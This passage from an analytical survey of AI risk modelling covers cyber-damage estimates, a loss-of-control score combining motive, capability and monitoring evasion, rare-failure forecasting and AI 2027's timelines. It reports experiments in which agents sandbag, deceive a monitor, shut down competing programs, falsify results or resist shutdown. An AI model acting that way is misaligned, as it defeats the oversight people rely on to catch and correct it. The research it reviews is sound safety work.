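The average in this formula depends heavily on the extremes. If the most likely value is 10 attackers, a range from 1 to 100 gives an average of 23.5, while a range from 5 to 20 gives 10.8.

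The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Because each run uses only one expert, the simulation preserves patterns such as an expert being pessimistic about every factor. This is an advantage over the MTAIR model of Carlsmith's argument, which drew each premise separately.

Within a run, however, the draws are independent, and the model does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers.

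Leaving out such a link makes the average too low, as it does in the MTAIR model. Suppose the invented case is equally likely to have 50 attackers, each with a 5% chance of success, or 150 attackers, each with a 15% chance. The average damage is $125 million, but multiplying the separate averages gives only $100 million.

The design makes every estimate conditional on a benchmark score. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because much but not all of the dependence between factors comes from how capable the AI is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls the assumption of independence "rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at others too. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs, so including every link would require still more expert judgments about how strongly each pair is related, and poor estimates could make the model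 worse.

### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions instead of the human experts. It answered in five roles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and a cybersecurity expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared the language model's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario, which both had estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes as much as 70% lower. Although the two sources agreed on most of the inputs, multiplying the factors together gave a much larger increase in total damage with the experts' estimates, in some cases more than ten times larger.

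The language model also made logical errors. It sometimes predicted less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said the system could also solve all the easier ones. People made mistakes too. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

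The comparison shows how much the result depends on who makes the estimates. Nobody knows the true values, so the human estimates are not necessarily correct. But if the language model's low estimates of quantities are mistaken, the eight scenarios that rely on it alone may understate the damage.

### What the nine models found

The table shows whether the average yearly damage in each scenario rose or fell when attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

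| Attacker | Target | Attack | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized firms | Invoice fraud by email | Up, the largest rise |
| Individual or very small group | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Up |
| Individual or very small group | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of logins for sale | Up |
| Professional crime group | Banks and online businesses | Overloading a service with traffic | Up |
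| Professional crime group | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Up |
| Professional crime group | Large companies | Ransomware | Down |
| State-level group | Regional electricity supplier | Sabotage | Up |
| State-level group | Major electricity supplier | Sabotage | Up |
| Elite state unit | Defence contractor | Espionage | Down |

The two falls are surprising because a capable attacker could ignore an unhelpful tool. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The language model's estimates allowed for the possibility that current AI tools mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowers the average of a lopsided distribution even if the most likely value stays the same, as in the PERT example. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the method and is not evidence about espionage or ransomware.

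Neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers included pairs of small and large targets to see whether AI would let groups move on to bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For electricity suppliers, the number of attackers aiming at large targets grew more than the number aiming at small ones, but successful attacks on large targets grew less.

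They also published detailed estimates for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The figures below come from the language model. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the range containing 90% of the simulated results.

| Quantity | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
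| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Total yearly damage | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million is almost the same as the $102 million calculated without AI, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, so AI may still have made a difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

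The most likely damage roughly doubles from late-2025 AI to AI that saturates both benchmarks. But for late-2025 AI alone, the top of the estimated range is about 200 times the bottom. The comparison between the two levels may still be more reliable than either total, because much of an error that affects both, such as a wrong number of criminal groups, cancels out. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for setting priorities.

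The ranges describe uncertainty about the yearly average, so they don't show how much damage could vary from one year to the next. Under the model, there is a 5% chance that the true average is higher than $1.7 billion. A single extraordinary attack could cost far more than a typical one, and the researchers think such cases need a separate model.

The totals also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system. The researchers suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker can get around a company's safeguards, but they left this factor out because determined attackers could usually do so in 2025.

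### Checking the models against yearly losses

Cybercrime causes losses every year, so researchers can test these models against recorded losses, which they cannot do with a forecast of human extinction. Murray and colleagues point out that flat recorded losses would be strong evidence against a model that predicted a tenfold rise in damage. SaferAI has not yet made this comparison.

Smaller predicted changes would be hard to detect. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in the next, for reasons that may not have involved AI. A predicted doubling could easily go unnoticed among such swings. Victims also tend to keep attacks secret, and public records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. The success rate in the formula depends on the number of failed attempts, which is even harder to count.

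Ozone modellers had a similar problem with natural variation, but they could also measure several gases in the atmosphere and reject model runs that didn't match the measurements. A comparable check for cyberattacks would measure how often attackers reach each step of an attack. Security companies might be able to do this from their own records of stopped attacks.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

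The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger doubts that the detailed models improve on asking the experts directly. He would show the experts everything known about a new AI system and ask them to estimate the total yearly damage. He thinks benchmark scores are a poor summary of such a system, and he did not think they revealed much about the potential impact of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

His main objection is that the formula leaves out how people react. If attacks become very profitable, attackers will launch many more. If losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software, though publicising many flaws at once could help attackers if companies are slow to install the fixes. An expert who estimates the total can roughly account for all of this.

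In the invented case, AI raised the damage from $100 million to $173 million. If the higher success rate then attracted 50% more attackers, the damage would rise to $259 million. If companies instead improved their defences until each step was as hard as before, the damage would return to $100 million. The SaferAI models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

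SaferAI's researchers replied that a direct estimate puts more strain on the experts' judgment. In their workshops, experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, but often interpreted even those differently. With a broad question, two experts might disagree because they imagine different attacks, and nobody would realize that was the reason. The researchers also cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts led to better estimates, though they admitted that these might not apply to their kind of model. They also argued that defenders need to know which step of an attack contributes most to the damage, which a single total does not show.

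Roger was not persuaded that agreement on narrow questions supports the method. If experts agree on every part but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine or about something the model omits. Multiplying the agreed parts then hides this disagreement behind a formula the organisers chose.

The SaferAI researchers accepted that the lack of reactions was probably the models' biggest drawback, but were not confident that direct estimates would handle reactions any better. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the detailed ones, but so far they have lacked the time and money.

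Murray and colleagues had already conceded part of Roger's case, writing that a more detailed breakdown will inevitably miss some routes that an expert's overall judgment might have covered. His objection seems strong against using the model to estimate the total, because the reactions it omits could change the answer as much as the AI does. The objection is weaker against using the model to compare the steps of an attack, which a direct estimate of the total cannot do. It still applies there, though, because attackers may change their methods once defenders strengthen one step.

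### A network with the defences inside

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Krystal Jackson and five co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a Bayesian network that includes defences from the start. The network estimates the probability of crossing a risk threshold, the point at which a danger becomes intolerable.

AI companies already publish thresholds for cyber risk, but most describe what a model can do in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and few contain numbers. The AI company Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Under an early version of OpenAI's framework, a model was high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations, but OpenAI later removed this figure.

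The Berkeley group's sample threshold is crossed if AI has changed attackers' methods so much that defenders can no longer keep up, or has changed them very suddenly. To make this measurable, the group divides it into variables. Its main example is phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving away information or access. The variables for phishing include how easily attackers can get AI models, how convincing the messages are and how well countermeasures work.

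A small invented example shows what a defensive variable adds. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI can write highly convincing messages, and a 60% chance that email filters still catch most of them. If the messages are convincing, the chance of crossing the threshold is 5% with good filters and 40% with poor ones. If they are not convincing, it is zero:

0.8 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.152, or about 15%

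If better filters raise the 60% to 90%, the result falls to about 7%. The SaferAI formula has no separate term for filters, so an expert would have to account for them when estimating the chance that a step succeeds.

Adding defences does not fully answer Roger's objection. Better filters lead attackers to change their messages, which leads defenders to change the filters again. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that a standard Bayesian network cannot represent such a loop. Modellers can represent it by copying each variable for every month or year, but then they need many more probabilities.

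SaferAI's models estimate the financial damage from one kind of attack, which a government could compare with the cost of preventing it. The Berkeley network instead estimates the probability that a situation deserves a label such as "high" or "intolerable". That probability could be a signal to delay a release, but someone must first decide how much risk is intolerable. The researchers regard this as a question for society that statistics cannot settle.

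They suggest several ways to check such a network. One is to give it only the data available before a known incident and see whether it predicts what followed. Their examples include an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The test resembles how engineers learn from near misses at nuclear plants, though a few publicised campaigns would not be enough to show that the network's probabilities are right.

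### Why SaferAI treats loss of control differently

Murray and colleagues intended their six steps to cover loss of control as well as misuse. But the third step requires a baseline without AI, and loss of control has none, since the danger comes from the AI systems themselves. There is also no established catalogue of the steps in a loss of control, like the one MITRE maintains for cyberattacks, and no yearly record of losses to compare with the result. SaferAI's researchers say they are now taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

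## A combined score for loss of control, tested in simulations

Loss of control has no yearly record of losses, so researchers who want to test a forecast of it have to simulate the failures. Yao Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave 13 AI models several separate tests and combined each model's results into one score. They then checked whether the score predicted how often the model did something harmful that a monitor missed in longer simulations.

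### Three factors and 29 tasks

The framework draws on theories of crime that explain harmful conduct as the result of motivation, ability and weak control combined. It divides loss of control into three factors and 13 narrower aspects.

| Factor | Aspects | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | 10 |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, cyber capability, capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 8 |
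| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 |

Sycophancy means putting a user's approval ahead of truth or safety. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether anyone is monitoring it. Sandbagging means hiding an ability on purpose.

Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. To test sycophancy, for instance, the researchers dispute a model's correct answer with increasingly forceful objections and record how soon it changes its answer. To test autonomy, they ask it to fix real software bugs. In one deception task, the model has just taken a sensitive action and must explain it to a second model that acts as a monitor.

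The researchers average the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiply the three results:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12. The real scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17.

### What multiplying assumes

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them at once. A model with bad motives and great ability remains controllable if it can't evade monitoring, and one that evades monitoring well but has little ability can do only limited harm. An average can be high even when one factor is low. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 on all three (0.63 against 0.5), but a lower product (0.081 against 0.125).

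The formula follows this reasoning only between factors. Within each factor it averages the aspects, so a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. A model that always recognised monitoring but never acted on it would still get 0.2 for evasion, because situational awareness is one of the five aspects. The models showed a similar gap, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness but 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage.

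Multiplying the scores also assumes that they share a meaningful scale, on which doubling any factor doubles the risk. But a score depends on how hard the test is. A harder set of software bugs would lower every model's capability score without making any model safer. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what makes language models misbehave, says that combining results across test environments and models is difficult even with a proper statistical model, partly because language models differ so much in ability and training.

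Some tasks may also be poor measures of their factor. For example, one curiosity task counts how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. These questions raise the model's score for misaligned motive, even though most users would welcome them.

The score also leaves out two ways people might lose control of AI even if one of the three factors is absent. They might notice what an AI system is doing and still be unable to stop it, in which case it would not need to evade monitoring. They might also hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them, which could happen even if the AI had no bad motive.

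### Twenty scenarios and 400 cases

The simulations fall into four groups: agents that change themselves or their abilities without permission, agents that undermine competitors, agents that pursue hidden aims, and agents that work together to get around restrictions. Each group has five scenarios of 20 cases, for a total of 400 cases across the four groups. The cases within a scenario differ only in surface details.

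In one scenario, an agent has to train a small model on a computer that is running out of memory, and another program is using much of what is left. The agent could make its own work more efficient, but it fails the test if it shuts down the other program and the monitor accepts its excuse. In another scenario, an agent compares a traditional algorithm with an AI system, finds that the traditional one is better, and can falsify the results.

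A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful action and the monitor misses it. The monitor is GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 also determines afterwards whether the harmful action took place, this time with a list of what to look for and access to the agent's files and tools.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84. The researchers also compared scores and failures for each of the 260 pairs of model and scenario, calculating the score from only the three aspects that the scenario involved. This correlation was 0.57 across all pairs and ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four groups.

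A correlation of 0.57 means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each failure rate comes from only 20 cases. If a model's true rate is 30%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The true correlation may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.57.

### How much 13 models can establish

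Thirteen is a small number for estimating a correlation. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation, r, to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.84 / 0.16) ≈ 1.22

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(13 − 3), or about 0.32, so the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.84. This converts back to a correlation between 0.54 and 0.95. The score would explain about 29% of the differences between models at the lower end and about 90% at the upper end.

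Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent. Five of the 13 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and two come from DeepSeek. If the five Qwen models carried only as much information as one, and the correlation stayed the same, the interval would widen to between 0.40 and 0.97. The relationship is very likely positive, but 13 models are too few to show whether it is moderate or nearly perfect.

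### Tests and failures made from the same parts

The main limitation is that the simulated failures come from the same framework as the score, which a larger sample would not change. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the list of 13, and the researchers chose the actions that count as failure to reflect all three. Some tests also closely resemble the scenarios. A model that can talk its way past a monitor in the deception task has an obvious advantage in a scenario where it must excuse shutting down another program.

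The study therefore shows that shorter tests of these behaviours predict longer tests that combine them. It can't show that the 13 aspects are the right ones, because no scenario involves a cause of failure outside the list. The ozone models, by contrast, were tested against measurements of the real atmosphere over Antarctica, which could reveal a reaction that the modellers had left out.

The failure rate also partly measures obedience, because some prompts encourage misbehavior. In one published example, the instructions told the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious software that the user wanted deleted. In another, they described fighting over resources as normal on that computer. An agent that misbehaves under such instructions may be following orders or playing a role. Using GPT-4.1 as both monitor and judge could distort the rate too, since the judge may overlook some of the same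 things as the monitor.

The results also give little support for multiplying the three factors rather than combining them in some other way. Huang and colleagues do not report how well a simple average, or any one factor alone, would have predicted the same failures. Other research suggests that many formulas might do well. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation the main exception. If most bad tendencies rise and fall together, almost any combination of them will rank models in roughly the right order. To test multiplication, researchers would need models that score high on two factors and close to zero on the third.

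### Why the score is not a probability

The correlation of 0.84 shows only that the scores and the failure rates lie close to a straight line. It would have been the same if every failure rate had been half as large. A score of 0.17 therefore does not mean a 17% chance of losing control, or even of failing a simulation. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases, although no model scored above 0.17.

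Multiplying measurements can give a probability, but each one has to be conditional on those before it, as in the chain rule. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive replies. They send it random prompts, keep those with the worst results, search nearby for prompts with results at least as bad, and repeat the process with a stricter threshold each time. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those also pass the second, and a fifth of those pass the third, the probability is:

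0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

Eshra and colleagues measure each of these fractions among prompts that have already passed the previous threshold. The motive, capability and evasion scores mostly come from unrelated tasks, and only the sabotage tasks measure evasion among runs in which the agent has completed something harmful. Even a correct probability would apply only to the prompts used, which Eshra and colleagues generate artificially. They warn that their figures do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

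### The case for the study

Despite these objections, the correlation is not trivial, because the score could have failed this test. In 22 of the 29 tasks, a model answers questions or takes part in a dialogue, whereas in every simulation it works as an agent with software tools. Its answers to multiple-choice questions could easily have been unrelated to what it does on a computer. *DecepEval* had already shown that a model can look among the safest under one set of conditions and be the worst under another.

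The score also reflected more than general ability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to its higher evasion score. The comparison supports measuring evasion separately, but it is weak evidence about current products because companies have since replaced both models.

The researchers then changed two of the factors and measured the effect on failures, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to behave better on the three motive aspects where it scored above 0.3: self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy. Separately, they told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at.

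| Change to Qwen3.5-27B or its monitor | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Training on the worst motive aspect | 28% |
| Training on the three worst motive aspects | 25% |
| Training on all five motive aspects | 25% |
| Better-informed monitor, no training | 30% |
| Training on the three worst, with the better-informed monitor | 22% |

Training on three aspects worked as well as training on all five and harmed the model's general abilities less. The model's average on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 85.7 after training on three aspects, and to 83.5 after training on all five aspects. The score was therefore useful for deciding what to fix, at least in this one model.

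The two effects were too small for the combined result to show whether they multiply or add. The failure rate should fall to about 23.4% (0.25 × 0.30 / 0.32) if they multiply and to 23% if they add. The measured rate was 22%, which fits both about equally well.

Training can also change tendencies that it does not target. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model towards one tendency would affect its others. The best forecasts correlated only about 0.35 with the measured effects. Developers who reduce one factor should therefore measure the other two again.

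### What earlier experiments support

The simulations also fill a gap that Uuk and colleagues found in their review of the evidence. Researchers can check a test by comparing it with an accepted standard for the same thing, but the reviewers left out this check because no such standard exists for the properties linked to loss of control. Huang's group used simulated failures as a substitute standard, so its quality depends on the quality of the simulations.

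The reviewers instead asked whether each study measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Three reviewers graded the answers independently and settled differences by majority vote. A failing grade on any question made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautious grades made the property "weakly" plausible or implausible, and mostly good grades made it "highly" so. They then combined the studies of each property and checked how much the outcome would change if the grading were stricter or more lenient.

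| Property | Strict grading | Reviewers' own grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking, persuasion, self-preservation, goal misgeneralization | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
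| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Goal misgeneralization means that a model learned a goal that produced good results in training but is not the one its developers intended. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments. The evidence on autonomous replication consists of two studies with conflicting results.

The reviewers call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. The evidence is weak mostly because the experiments were artificial, and few of the studies found that a property was absent. The evidence may even look stronger than it is, because the reviewers favoured influential papers, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results.

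Situational awareness shows how quickly such a judgment can become outdated and how much it depends on the test. The reviewers considered it weakly implausible, based on models available up to mid-2025. Huang's group tested newer models and found that it scored highest among the evasion aspects. The two groups also measured different things. The reviewers worried that a model might recognise a public benchmark from memorisation, without knowing anything about its own situation. In Huang's tasks, a model has to identify its current stage of development or find a monitoring program among the files on its computer.

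No study in the review received a good grade for how well its results hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape control would be too dangerous to run. The same limit applies to simulations, where a model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

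### From a small test to a whole deployment

Even a realistic simulation has too few cases to reveal rare failures. A company might test a model on a few thousand requests before it handles billions. Williams and colleagues, who predicted misbehaviour from real conversations at OpenAI, give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one.

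Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before anyone has seen them. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request a model refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Even a test with no failures may show that some requests are more likely than others to cause one.

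They then look at how the highest values of p grow as the number of requests increases. For this they convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For many kinds of random quantity, the logarithm of this share falls in nearly a straight line at the top of the range:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. To find the level that only one request in n exceeds, we set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

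ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In a hypothetical test, one request in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%, so −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The forecast is based on −ln p continuing to fall by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Rarity of the request | −ln p | Elicitation probability, p | Source |
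|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

The researchers can also use these values to calculate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which is 1 minus the probability that every request passes safely. This chance can be high even if each request is very unlikely to cause a failure. With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is about 63%.

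### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts, which they compared with results from up to 90,000 requests. For the most dangerous request, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

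They also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under many sets of instructions, and the forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model's choices in such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

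The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test and that the test requests are of the same kinds as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Suppose one request in 100 million belongs to a kind that makes a model drop its safeguards. A test of a million requests would probably include none, while a deployment of 10 billion would include about 100. The fitted line would describe only the ordinary requests, so the forecast would be too low.

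They found errors in this direction with real data. They used toxic messages that people had sent to a chatbot to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

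Another approach makes rare failures more common, then corrects the estimate for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If a harmful reply is 10,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This avoids extrapolating beyond the observed data, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

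They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small set of tasks to forecast the failures in a large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in an artificial game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of about 14 in an artificial maze with rare traps. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training typically cut it by a factor of about three.

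These methods have so far forecast single behaviours, usually in a single reply. An evaluator could combine them with Huang's scenarios by running each case many times, estimating the chance that the agent does harm and escapes notice, and extrapolating to a larger deployment. Unlike the loss-of-control score, the result would be a real frequency, but it would apply only to deployments whose tasks resemble the 20 scenarios. It would also count incidents that a monitor missed. To forecast loss of control, an evaluator would still need to estimate how many of these incidents people could not later correct.

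## AI 2027 and the simulation of AI progress

The number of AI failures people could correct depends on how companies, governments and AI systems respond to one another. One way to study these responses is to write a detailed scenario. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. The group supported the scenario with calculations of how fast AI would improve, so *AI 2027* is a good test of whether a scenario can replace an integrating model.

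### What the team calculated and what it narrated

OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps develop the next. The agents automate coding in early 2027 and most AI research later that year, while China steals one of the models and races to catch up. Researchers then find evidence that the newest agent, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems later kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and regains control, but a small group of people gains enormous power.

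| Part of the scenario | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Date when AI automates coding | Simulation based on trends and expert estimates |
| Speed of AI research after that | Simulation based on estimates of human research time |
| Agent-4's goals | Arguments about how training shapes AI systems |
| Theft, race and government response | Judgment, helped by role-playing exercises |
| The committee's decision and its results | The writers' choice, with one ending for each decision |

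The two endings of AI 2027 share the same calculations up to the committee's decision, so the calculations cannot show which ending is more likely. Ozone modellers chose the emissions and used equations to calculate the damage. AI 2027 uses equations only for the pace of AI progress, and its writers decided what damage follows. The simulation uses no measured rate of deception or reward hacking.

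### Extending a trend in task length

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend, measured by the nonprofit METR, in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more reliably.

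If the horizon doubles every T months, the wait for a superhuman coder is:

wait = T × n, where n = log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The forecasters also gave substantial weight to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

wait = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table applies both formulas to a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

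| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 42 months | 28 months |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 58 months | 34 months |
| 100 years of work | 88 months | 39 months |

On the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so the required horizon, which nobody knows, hardly affects the forecast. The choice of curve affects it much more.

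The second method starts with the date when AI systems will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close each gap between that benchmark and real work, such as handling larger codebases. Most of these times are expert judgments.

In the Monte Carlo simulation of the second method, forecaster Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2025 to beyond 2050. After he allowed for factors outside the models, his median was 2030. The scenario's date of March 2027 is earlier than both medians.

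### The feedback loop

A separate calculation covers the takeoff, the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each stage, the team estimated how long people would need to make the same progress without AI help, then divided that time by how much AI speeds up research. The speedup grows during the stage because better AI makes research faster, which produces better AI.

Suppose a stage would take people D years, and the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each step of progress, from m₀ at the start to m₁ at the end. The stage then takes:

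time = D × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

With a stage of four years and a speed-up that rises from 5 to 25, roughly the team's values for the first stage, the result is:

4 × (0.20 − 0.04) / 1.61 ≈ 0.4 years, or about 5 months

At a constant speed-up of 5, the stage would take almost 10 months, so the feedback halves the time. It shortens later stages even more. A stage that would take people 19 years takes less than four months if the speed-up rises from 25 to 250.

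The equation combines its inputs correctly, but nobody had measured a speed-up of 25 or observed the research that would take people 19 years. Both numbers came from judgment, whereas the equivalent inputs in the ozone models were reaction rates measured in laboratories.

### Criticism of the curve

Published criticism focused mainly on the faster curve, which critics thought had little support in the historical data. The curve becomes infinite on nearly the same date whatever the starting point, so evidence about current AI barely changes a forecast based on it. If the starting horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, a one-month horizon would arrive 27 months later with a constant doubling time, but only 8 months later on the faster curve. Critics also noted that a graph the team had shared publicly did not match a typical run of the model, and that the RE-Bench forecast relied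 on a guess about the maximum score.

The forecasters apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve, the one based on the difference between companies' internal and public models. They also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the second method, but defended the guessed maximum as better than fitting no curve. Lifland's revised forecast was noticeably but not greatly later.

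They kept the faster curve as a possibility. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, which a constant doubling time can never produce. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it does not show that the bend had begun by 2025, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

### A new model and three revisions

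In December 2025 the group replaced both calculations with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and then drives an intelligence explosion.

In the last stage, better AI speeds up research, but new improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the first effect outweighs the second. Suppose each doubling of AI software's efficiency requires 50% more research than the last. If a doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one takes 75% as long (1.5 / 2), and progress accelerates. If it makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes 25% longer (1.5 / 1.2), and progress slows.

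The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because its assumed speed-ups before that point were smaller. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier again.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 (in the scenario) |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the old model |
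| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers, likely in 2027 |

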